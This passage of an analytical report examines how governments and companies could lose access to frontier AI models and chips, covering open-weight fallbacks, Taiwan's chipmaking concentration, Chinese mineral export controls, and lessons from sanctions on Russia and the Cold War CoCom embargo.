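Only an access agreement could preserve use of the very best models. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to ask for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for their own users. But no court can force Washington to honour such a promise in an emergency. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a huge data-centre project. The November 2026 rule still requires licences for advanced chips sent there, unless every company in the deal is preapproved.

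The history of satellite navigation suggests that allies won't be satisfied with assurances. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its decades of alliance with the United States. At the G7 summit in June 2026, President Macron warned American leaders about the damage they would do if they could turn off AI overnight, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

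Contracts help even less. A customer can demand three months' notice before a supplier ends a service, but the supplier may not get that much notice itself. Anthropic had only 90 minutes' notice.

A user who runs a model on their own hardware does not need the supplier for daily operation. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic hardware for government and critical infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open model to a national language would cost under $10 million. Testing models and training people to run them would cost tens of millions a year. Small states can spend less by sharing a centre, but the host country could then cut off its partners.

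One recommendation is to use at least two suppliers, preferably from both the United States and China, and to keep an open-weight model as a third option. To prepare for a switch, engineers have to send all requests through one piece of software, so that they can change the model in one place. They also need a set of their own tasks with known answers to test the other models, because a prompt that works well on Fable 5 may fail on another model. Finally, they have to practise the switch, or they may not discover what is missing until the day of the cutoff.

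### A downloaded model still needs chips

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and later released its weights for anyone to download. Neither Moonshot nor any government can remotely switch off a downloaded copy. At one byte per parameter, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters occupy 2.8 terabytes, which would take a little over six hours to download on a one-gigabit-per-second link.

Running it is harder. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the parameters takes

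2,800 ÷ 141 ≈ 20 chips.

The chips must also hold each user's conversation in memory and serve many users at once. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 chips. At eight per server, that means eight servers drawing about 80 kilowatts, which a bank or ministry can manage but most small companies can't.

Many users of open-weight models therefore rent the hardware. In a July letter to the White House and the Commerce Department, the Little Tech Association, a group of start-ups and investors, said it expected users to ordinarily reach models of this size through specialised cloud providers. Those users can switch to another cloud if one closes their account. But they still face the problem that Nayara had, and they may all need a new provider in the same week.

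### How far behind is the open-weight fallback?

On July 23 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models tried to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. In the other, they had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

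| Result | Kimi K3 | Best closed American models | GLM-5.2, the best open model in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | Not stated |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed the network | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the two best | Not stated |

Kimi K3 was well behind, but it got six steps further than an open model released a month earlier. The exploit test had only 41 tasks and the network had no defenders, so neither result is an exact measure of how the models would do against a real company.

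The gap is smaller for an ordinary customer than in the table, because the institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. A foreign bank that subscribes to Fable 5 gets the version with safeguards, which refuses much of this work or passes it to Opus 4.8. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, which is as convenient for criminals as it is for a security team that wants to test its own network.

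*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A long test run cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than $1 with V4-Pro.

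Kimi K3 came closer to American models outside cybersecurity. It beat Fable 5 at building the visible parts of websites and ranked above Opus 4.8 for general text, at 40 percent lower cost, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). These rankings rely on users' votes and may overstate its ability. Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that it was at least four months behind overall, and probably six.

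A user cut off from every American model in July 2026 would thus have lost roughly half a year of progress in model capability, which most office work can tolerate. The loss is more serious for defenders, because an attacker with a stolen account may still have the newest model. Half a year also matters more when models improve quickly.

A user who falls back on open models can keep pace as long as developers keep releasing better ones. If the releases stop, a user who starts six months behind will be 18 months behind after a year.

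### Washington and Beijing can both restrict open models

In July 2026, reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models divided the industry. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others signed a statement in favour of open models, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The Little Tech Association proposed distinguishing between a service run by a Chinese company and a downloaded model running on American hardware, as long as no foreign company keeps control of the model or receives data from it.

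On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report opposing US companies' use of Chinese AI models. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, and warned that companies would need years to remove the models later. They want to keep the models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure and to support American open models instead, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

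These are recommendations, and even as law they would not bind a French hospital, though they could bind a French company that sells to the US government. If Washington blocked access to American closed models and pressed allies to reject Chinese open ones, a European user could lose both its main service and its best fallback because of one government's decisions. American open models would help only if they were good enough and the user had already downloaded them.

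China, as the supplier, could also close the route. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

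Lutnick's letter cut off access to a running model, whereas the Chinese draft would leave such access open and control transfers of the model itself. Existing downloads of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 should be safe under the draft. Their successors might need a licence, which officials could refuse even if it were a simplified one.

China's commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. Beijing has a reason to keep that promise, because open releases have won Chinese developers a large following abroad. National Law Review reports that Chinese models process about 61 percent of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. But a user who wants protection against a change of policy has to download each good model when it is released, because the next one may not be openly available.

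### What Europe is building and buying

European governments have begun to pay for capacity of their own.

| Programme | Budget | What it is meant to provide | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion, within a €200 billion investment target | Four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Announced February 2025 |
| JUPITER supercomputer, Germany | About €500 million | About 24,000 Nvidia chips | Opened September 2025 |
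| EU sovereign cloud tender | Up to €180 million over six years | Cloud services for EU institutions | Opened October 2025 |
| UK public computing power | £2 billion | Twenty times as much capacity | By 2030 |
| UK Sovereign AI Unit | £500 million | Investment in British AI companies | Launched April 2026 |
| UK AI hardware plan | £1.1 billion | Includes a £750 million supercomputer | Supercomputer planned for 2030 |

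The European Commission hopes to mobilise the €200 billion mostly from private investors. If all five gigafactories open at full size, they will have about 500,000 chips between them. Colossus 2, a single American data centre, already has about 550,000, by Woodward and Rogoyski's count. European industry also pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry.

This is too little to keep up with the leading developers. The cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect single runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. Catching up with an old model gets cheaper, because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. After three years that comes to

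2^(36 ÷ 8) ≈ 23 times less.

A determined government can therefore train its own version of a model from a few years ago, but it can usually get a better model by downloading a newer one.

The same hardware looks much more useful for running models. Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. At 64 chips per copy, it could run about 85 copies of Kimi K3 if all other work on the machine stopped. That would probably cover the most important work of ministries, hospitals and power companies, but not the needs of the country's private businesses. A group of British firms is also using Isambard-AI to build an open-weight national model, which it planned to release in late 2026.

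Other countries are making similar purchases, and most still depend on American or Chinese suppliers. About 70 percent of the national projects in a CNAS index have a foreign partner, usually American. The Emirati model K2 Think and Singapore's SEA-LION both build on Alibaba's Qwen. They would keep working if Alibaba stopped publishing its models, but their makers would need a different base model for the next version. France's Mistral is the only developer outside the United States and China that observers consistently describe as close to the frontier, according to National Law Review.

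Europe's new data centres will also depend on imported chips, mostly Nvidia's. If Washington stopped selling them, JUPITER and Isambard-AI would keep running.

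## What backups do American and allied developers have?

The US government can block sales of those chips, but American companies need Taiwan to make them. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). Most of its best factories are in Taiwan, about 160 kilometres from the Chinese coast. China claims the island as its territory and could blockade it. China also produces nearly all of the world's gallium and refines most rare earths, which American manufacturers need.

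### Dies, packaging and memory

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking depend on which chips count as advanced. Bloomberg Economics estimates that Taiwan had 62 percent of capacity for cutting-edge logic chips in 2024 (Insurance Journal, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, gives 92 percent from older data. The paper also puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90 percent. Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS.

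Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. They could get more dies by outbidding phone makers, but there were almost no other buyers to outbid for packaging or memory.

The supply of dies has since tightened too. AI chips take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and should take 86 percent in 2027, according to SemiAnalysis forecasts reported in The Decoder. Moving a quarter of the phone industry's 3-nanometre wafers to AI would yield about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin chips, but such a shift can't be repeated many times. CNAS reports that TSMC has already refused extra capacity to Nvidia and to Broadcom, which helps Google design its chips.

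South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and even the American supplier, Micron, makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. SK Hynix depends on TSMC for the logic die at the bottom of each stack of HBM4, the newest generation. Its chief executive has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

Taiwan and South Korea also share an energy risk. Each gets about 30 to 40 percent of its electricity from natural gas, much of it imported in liquefied form, according to Epoch AI. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 disrupted a fifth of the world's liquefied gas supply. A longer interruption could raise the cost of making dies and memory at the same time, or even cut power to the factories that make them.

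### What Arizona can make

TSMC's main backup outside Taiwan is in Phoenix, Arizona, where it plans to invest $265 billion. The dates in the table come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and UDN's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用*.

| Arizona plant | What it makes or will make | Status or target |
|---|---|---|
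| First TSMC factory | 4-nanometre chips | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3-nanometre chips | Machines due from late 2026, volume production in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2-nanometre chips and a successor | Machines due in September 2027, volume production by 2030 |
| Fourth | 2-nanometre family | Early construction |
| Fifth | Not announced | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026 |
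| TSMC packaging plant | CoWoS and stacked chips | Early construction, due to open by 2029 |
| Amkor packaging plant | Packaging for Apple and Nvidia | Due to be built by mid-2027 and start production in early 2028 |

According to Wccftech's *TSMC’s Arizona Plant Finally Turns a Profit After Four Years of Struggle*, TSMC's first Arizona factory produces 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, or 120,000 to 360,000 a year. Epoch AI's figures imply that the four big AI chip designers used about 400,000 advanced wafers in 2025. If the factory had made only their dies, it could have supplied 30 to 90 percent of them that year.

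In practice, the Arizona factory also makes other chips. Apple expects to get more than 100 million from it in 2026. If they average 100 square millimetres, about 600 fit on a wafer, so Apple alone would need around 14,000 wafers a month. The factory's 4-nanometre process can make Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but not its Rubin chips or Google's latest chips, which need a 3-nanometre process.

Packaging is a harder limit. Nvidia's Blackwell wafers from Arizona go back to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA to send Arizona Blackwell chips back to Taiwan for final assembly*. Amkor's Arizona plant won't start production until 2028, so for at least another year a blockade of Taiwan would also stop most AI chips from Arizona. The factory would have dies it couldn't finish, much as Huawei has dies without enough HBM.

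The Arizona factories don't have spare capacity. According to CNAS, customers have already booked all of the fourth factory's output. If Taiwan stopped making chips, Apple, AMD and Nvidia would all want the same Arizona wafers, and somebody would have to decide how to divide them.

When TSMC has finished all its announced factories, about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* doubts that the new plants will make a difference soon enough, partly because labour and water are short. Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* forecasts that the US share of world output, counting all kinds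 of chips, will be only about 10 percent in 2030.

### What could Samsung and Intel take over?

Samsung is spending about $45 billion on two factories in Taylor, Texas, with Tesla as the first major customer. Samsung is the only company that makes advanced dies and HBM and can package them together. Intel is expanding in Arizona, where it began making its own processors on its newest process in late 2025. It has also announced a campus in Ohio that could cost $100 billion. Nvidia has agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and work with it on AI chips.

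Neither could take over TSMC's orders quickly. Each foundry has its own rules for laying out transistors and wires, so Nvidia couldn't send its Rubin files to Samsung unchanged. Its engineers might need a year to redo the design and test it. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 more weeks then pass between making a die and shipping the finished chip. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, cites an estimate of 20 months for other companies to catch up with TSMC, which seems about right for the first chips. Large volumes would take longer, because a new factory takes two to four years to build.

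A chip designer could save most of the first year of a switch to Samsung or Intel by preparing a version of its chip for that manufacturer in advance. Few do, because this ties up scarce engineers on a chip that may never sell.

Packaging might be easier to move. Intel joins dies and memory with its own method at a plant in New Mexico, and it accepts dies from other foundries. Nvidia would have to redesign the package, but it could keep using dies made in Arizona. Japan is funding another option, Rapidus, which plans to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips from 2027 but has no record of commercial production.

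### Several chip brands, several clouds

The leading American labs buy computing from several suppliers. Anthropic, for example, uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million TPUs. In April 2026 it signed a deal for several more gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027, mostly in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. Amazon remains its main cloud provider and training partner, but Anthropic also sells Claude through the Google and Microsoft clouds.

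OpenAI started out using Nvidia chips in Microsoft's cloud. In October 2025 it agreed to use six gigawatts of AMD chips, and a month later it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud. It also rents from Oracle. In 2026 it presented its first chip, Jalapeño, which it designed with Broadcom.

These arrangements protect the labs against many ordinary problems. If a new Nvidia chip has a design fault, Anthropic can adapt its software and shift work to TPUs. If Amazon's cloud fails or Amazon raises its prices, Anthropic can run Claude on Google's cloud. Having an alternative also helps the labs negotiate with suppliers.

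But TSMC makes all of these chips. Nvidia's Rubin, AMD's MI350 and Google's newest TPU use its 3-nanometre process, Blackwell uses a 4-nanometre one, and Amazon's Trainium2 uses a 5-nanometre one. OpenAI also chose TSMC for Jalapeño. The chips' designers also compete for the same packaging and for memory from the same three companies.

A simple model shows how much the shared foundry matters. Let *c* be the chance in a given year that TSMC stops, and *p* the chance that any one designer fails to deliver for reasons of its own. A lab that buys from *n* designers loses all of them with probability

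c + (1 − c) × pⁿ.

If *c* is 3 percent and *p* is 10 percent, a lab with one designer has a 12.7 percent chance of losing its supply. A second designer cuts that to 4 percent and a third to 3.1 percent. Adding more designers can't bring it below 3 percent. These probabilities are made up, but any others would give the same pattern.

Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 TPU production from four million to three million, reportedly because Google couldn't get enough CoWoS, TSMC's advanced chip packaging. A lab that had turned to TPUs because Nvidia was sold out would have faced the same bottleneck. Capacity can also shift between products, as in March 2026, when Nvidia reassigned TSMC capacity planned for H200s to Rubin.

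Geography adds to the risk because TSMC makes most of its 3- and 5-nanometre chips at one complex in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. A January 2025 earthquake in the region ruined wafers and cost the company about $160 million. TSMC is now adding three packaging plants in Chiayi, an hour's drive north, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2026 that the supply chain should be as "diversified and as redundant" as possible. Nvidia nevertheless plans to spend about $150 billion a year in Taiwan, up from $10 billion to $15 billion five years ago, according to The Telegraph India's *China flexes military presence near Taiwan during major global techology event*. Even as chip production in Arizona grows, Nvidia's dependence on Taiwan is probably increasing in absolute terms.

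### China's hold on minerals

China can put pressure on American manufacturers without a blockade by restricting mineral exports. On December 3, 2024, the day after Washington restricted HBM exports, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and some carmakers had to stop production within weeks. In October it announced a much broader rule, similar in principle to the American foreign direct product rule, that would have covered foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths.

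Trump and Xi then met in South Korea and agreed on a truce, and China suspended both the ban and the October rule. The ban was due to return on November 27, 2026. On November 24, China extended the pause to January 27, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. The table's production shares for gallium and antimony are US Geological Survey estimates for 2025.

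| Material | China's share | Use in chips and data centres | Chinese controls on sales to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 99% of primary production | Lasers for optical links, power chips | Ban paused to January 27, 2027 |
| Germanium | Largest producer, share not published | Optical fibre, some fast chips | Ban paused to January 27, 2027 |
| Antimony | 36% of mining | Flame retardants in cables and circuit boards | Ban paused to January 27, 2027 |
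| Rare earths | About 90% of refining | Magnets in chipmaking tools and hard drives | April 2025 licences remain; October 2025 rule paused to January 10 |

None of these materials makes up much of an AI processor, which is mostly silicon and copper. A ban would first hurt the makers of optical links, power equipment and machine tools. That gives AI developers more time than a halt at TSMC would, but a data centre can't link thousands of chips without optical parts.

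Beijing could have answered the new American rule on rented chips in November by letting the pause on gallium run out, and it still has that option. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" if Washington's next chip restrictions go further.

### Stockpiles and new refineries

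American buyers got around China's export ban while it was in force. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, more than in almost the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, so much of it was probably Chinese. Chinese companies also use third countries to get Nvidia chips, and Beijing has the same trouble stopping this trade as Washington does.

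Stockpiling gallium is cheap. The United States uses only about 20 tonnes of the metal a year, so at $1,000 a kilogram a five-year supply would cost

5 × 20,000 kg × $1,000 = $100 million.

Demand for gallium also grows far more slowly than demand for computing power. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a $12 billion mineral reserve for manufacturers. Gallium is hard to source for the reserve because almost all of it comes from China. The reserve can buy Chinese gallium while the pause lasts, but Beijing might end the pause in response to a sudden large order.

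New production will take longer. The companies gave the dates below when they announced the projects or began construction, and such projects often run late.

| Project | Material | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoa and Sojitz, Western Australia | Gallium, 100 tonnes a year | End of 2026 |
| MP Materials, United States | Rare earth magnets | 2028 |
| Perpetua Resources, Idaho | Antimony | 2028 |
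| Korea Zinc, Tennessee | Gallium, germanium and antimony | From 2029 |

Gallium can come soonest because it is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium, so Alcoa only has to add equipment to an existing refinery. If the Australian plant reaches full output, it will produce five times as much gallium as the United States uses, though Japan and other partners will want some of it. A new mine takes much longer. Perpetua spent about eight years getting permits before it could start building.

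Price is a further risk, because China can sell gallium cheaply enough to ruin new competitors and has little reason to keep prices high once they open. The same risk in rare earths led the Pentagon to guarantee MP Materials a minimum price in 2025. Without such a guarantee, investors may not finish plants that are profitable only while China restricts exports.

### What would a blockade of Taiwan do?

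Bloomberg Economics modelled a year-long air and sea blockade of Taiwan. It assumed that either no chips could leave the island or the materials for making them could not get in. It also assumed that production in industries that need chips would fall as much as the chip supply, and that the United States and China would impose 50 percent tariffs on each other. In this scenario, the world would lose 62 percent of its cutting-edge logic chips and 31 percent of less advanced ones, and inventories would run out within weeks.

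A total blockade of Taiwan would lower world output by 5.3 percent in the first year. China would lose 8.9 percent of its output and the United States 3.2 percent. Bloomberg thinks such a blockade is unlikely because it could escalate into war without guaranteeing China control of Taiwan. It expects that somebody would break or lift the blockade well before a year had passed.

Other estimates vary widely. The Institute for Economics and Peace puts the fall in world output at 2.8 percent, or $2.7 trillion, according to Vision of Humanity. The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees* reports a Rhodium Group calculation that chip-using industries could lose up to $1.6 trillion in annual revenue, before counting sanctions or fighting. Jacobs describes a 2022 industry study that projected an 11 percent drop in American output, more than three times Bloomberg's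 figure.

None of these estimates covers AI chips separately, but the loss of AI chip production would be greater than 62 percent. TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, almost all of it in Taiwan, so at most about a tenth of normal production could continue at first. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing capacity, would normally have 260 a year later, and loses 5 percent of its chips to failure each year. With a tenth of normal production, it would have only about 111 units after a year.

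American developers would keep the chips they already had, which are most of the world's, and their models would keep running. They would have to drop most plans for larger training runs and choose between using their chips for research and serving paying customers. European developers that rent from American clouds might be served last.

The gap with China would narrow. At a tenth of the normal rate, Nvidia's expected 2026 shipments would fall from 23 million H100 equivalents to about 2.3 million. Huawei's 880,000 would then equal nearly 40 percent of Nvidia's output, up from less than 4 percent. This assumes Huawei could still get the smuggled Korean memory that some of its chips need, which is doubtful with warships around Taiwan.

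If the factories had stood idle for lack of materials, exports might take months to restart after ships could sail again, and the first finished AI chips would follow later still. A war would be worse, since it could destroy the factories. Bloomberg estimates that a war would reduce world output by 9.6 percent, without counting the minerals that Beijing would probably stop exporting at once.

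## What do Russia and the Cold War embargo show about long cutoffs?

Estimates of a Taiwan blockade's effects come from models, but two real cutoffs have lasted for years. Western governments have restricted sales of electronics to Russia since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. An earlier alliance kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1994.

### How far Russia's imports fell

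Western governments share a list of 50 kinds of goods that Russian weapons makers most need, from chips to machine tools. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half in value and have not recovered. China supplied 25 to 30 percent of them before the war and now supplies about 75 percent.

Russia no longer publishes detailed trade figures, so the two researchers added up what other countries report selling to it. Sellers have a reason to hide such trade, and the United Arab Emirates reports none of it. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) warn in the tracker's previous edition that this method undercounts evasion.

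For chips, the undercount may even reverse the result. Trade partners' figures show that sales of the most sensitive chips to Russia in 2022 and 2023 fell to between a third and a half of their pre-invasion level. But Russian customs records show imports of the same chips rising, mostly from Hong Kong and China, according to *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*. Reuters bought such records and counted at least $2.6 billion of computer parts and electronics entering Russia between April and October 2022, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Sources Sanctions-Busting $2.6B in Tech Since Invading Ukraine* (2022). At least $777 million of that was products of American companies such as Intel and AMD, though the companies said they had stopped shipping to Russia.

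*Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) uses the most detailed data, Russian records of individual shipments from 2016 to 2023. The records list each product's brand as well as the seller's country, which makes it possible to tell a German machine resold by a Turkish trader from a Chinese substitute. The paper compares Western and other brands of the same product in the same month, which controls for changes in Russian demand for that product.

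Direct sales of Western brands to Russia fell by about 70 percent. For every $100 of direct trade Russia lost in dual-use goods (those with civil and military uses), about $20 came back through traders in neutral countries. Russian buyers replaced another $23 with non-Western brands, leaving more than half unreplaced. For industrial goods, about $60 of every $100 was replaced.

The shipment records leave out most goods that enter through Kazakhstan and other members of Russia's customs union, so the true replacement rate is probably somewhat higher. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, looked for such rerouting by matching each country's purchases from the EU with its sales of the same product to Russia, using UN trade data from 2019 to 2024. Direct EU sales fell sharply, while China, India, Turkey and some countries around the Caspian Sea increased their sales of comparable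 goods to Russia. Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence of large-scale rerouting through the customs union, although Western sales of network equipment to the union's other members did rise.

Official figures can also be badly wrong. They show Russia's processor imports falling from 537,000 in 2023 to 37,000 in 2024. But Rikor, a Russian server maker, says it alone bought more than 120,000 in 2024, according to TechSpot.

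### What the detour costs

Western brands became about 25 percent more expensive than they would otherwise have been, Chupilkin and colleagues found. Those brands made up roughly 35 percent of Russia's imports under sanctions, so the average cost across all imports was

0.25 × 0.35 ≈ 9 percent.

Risinger and Hilgenstock give a far higher figure for war-critical goods from China. In 2025 Russia paid about four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300 percent. But across all its suppliers, Russia's premium over the world price was below 50 percent for most of the war. Both figures can be right, because China may sell the same category of goods very cheaply elsewhere. Russian factories may also be buying better versions within each category. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, and the researchers don't claim that sanctions caused the rest.

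Supply routes can close quickly when banks fear penalties. Russia bought $1 million to $10 million a month of one group of electronics from India in 2023. In July 2024, a US Treasury official reportedly wrote to Indian banks, hinting at penalties for banks that handled such deals. Purchases reached $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September.

### Missiles need far fewer chips than models do

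Ukrainian officials still regularly find Western parts in Russian weapons. A factory building 100 missiles a month with 50 imported chips in each would need 5,000 small chips a month, which would fit in a suitcase. It could buy them from dozens of traders, so losing one supplier would hardly matter.

A large AI cluster needs thousands of matching processors, a fast network and technical support. Few traders can supply all that, and an order of this size is hard to hide.

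The largest known delivery of AI servers to Russia came through India. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that a Mumbai drug company had exported 1,111 Dell servers, worth $300 million, to Russia between April and August. Each holds eight H100-class processors, so Russia may have received nearly 8,900. The shipments coincided with the surge in Indian electronics sales, but the trade figures don't show whether the servers were part of it. Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD imports in Russia fell by up to 95%* describes the same route, from Malaysia through India.

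There does not seem to be a public total for Russia. Even if ten times as many chips arrived, they would come to about 89,000 H100e, roughly a thirtieth of ChinaTalk's estimate for China.

### Sberbank and Yandex

The state-controlled bank Sberbank and the search company Yandex lead Russian AI, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders*. Yandex bought its best-documented chips before the war. By 2021 it had three supercomputers with a total of about 3,800 Nvidia A100s, equivalent to roughly 1,200 H100s. INF Tech's rented cluster in Indonesia is more than four times as powerful as all three combined. What Yandex has added since is not public.

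Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, has called graphics cards the hardest hardware to replace (Marrow, *Russia's Sberbank CEO names graphics cards as trickiest hardware to replace*). The bank began testing Chinese AI chips in September 2025. In May 2026, Gref said the bank was not yet using any in its work but hoped to gradually start running its GigaChat model on them (Vedomosti, *Греф заявил о планах использовать китайские чипы для GigaChat*, 2026).

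Sberbank would be joining a long queue for Chinese chips. ByteDance alone has ordered $5.6 billion worth of Huawei's Ascend 950PR chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. VTB, another Russian bank, has partly avoided the problem by opening an AI centre in China, where it already uses Chinese chips. The bank said equipment was hard to test and obtain in Russia, according to RB.RU's *Греф заявил о планах Сбера перейти на китайские чипы для GigaChat*.

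In September 2026 Gref said Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and blamed a shortage of computing power, Kommersant reported. He said the winners now are those who can run many experiments at once, and he feared the lag would persist, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva. In November he said Sberbank might buy data-centre companies (Kommersant). That would give it buildings and existing machines but no new source of chips.

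Six months is a surprisingly small gap for a country with so little computing power. Gref may be understating it because he has a product to sell. Russian developers can also build on Chinese open-weight models, which could help explain the small gap.

Kiselev's *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026) calls GigaChat a niche product used mainly by the Russian state. Kiselev thinks sanctions are only part of the reason and also blames weak property rights and the emigration of specialists. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, now runs Nebius, a Dutch company that signed a multibillion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Sanctions can't explain why Russia has struggled for decades to turn inventions into products, but they do stop Sberbank from simply ordering Nvidia chips.

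### How the Cold War embargo worked

The Western allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949. It grew to 17 members, including the United States, most of NATO and Japan. Delegates met in Paris to agree on lists of goods that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc, and each government licensed its own exporters. CoCom was not based on a treaty, but the United States could put pressure on other countries because a 1951 law threatened to cut off American aid to those that did not cooperate (Wallerstein and Snyder, *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*).

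Members could ask for exceptions, which ran into the thousands each year during the détente of the 1970s, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025). After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, members agreed to stop requesting them for Soviet buyers. Only the United States controlled what happened to its goods after their first export, so a computer sold legally to a company in Western Europe could be re-exported fairly easily.

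### Copying IBM

In the 1960s Soviet planners chose to copy IBM's System/360 mainframe computers. This saved them the cost of designing their own and let them run IBM's software. Copying also caused a delay, because engineers can't copy a machine until somebody else has finished it. The Soviet versions, called Ryad, arrived seven to eight years after the originals. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated the American lead in several fields.

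| Technology | American lead in the mid-1980s |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
| Mainframes | 7 to 8 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |
| Fast magnetic disks | About 10 years |

These figures compare the dates when each side first delivered a similar product. For mainframes, the CIA added about four years to allow for quantity, quality and cost. Companies outside the Communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

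Soviet agencies also smuggled what they could not copy. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB officers were collecting foreign technology, with the help of front companies and bribed customs officials. But the buyers often hindered one another. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, cites accounts from Soviet archives in which a truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer.

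### Eight milling machines for Leningrad

Companies inside the alliance committed the best-known breach. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by Toshiba, agreed to sell a Soviet trade agency four machines for cutting ship propellers. Each was two storeys high and could move its tools along nine axes at once. CoCom banned the export of machines with three or more such axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that it was exporting a simpler model, and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls under a similar false description. Four smaller machines followed in 1983.

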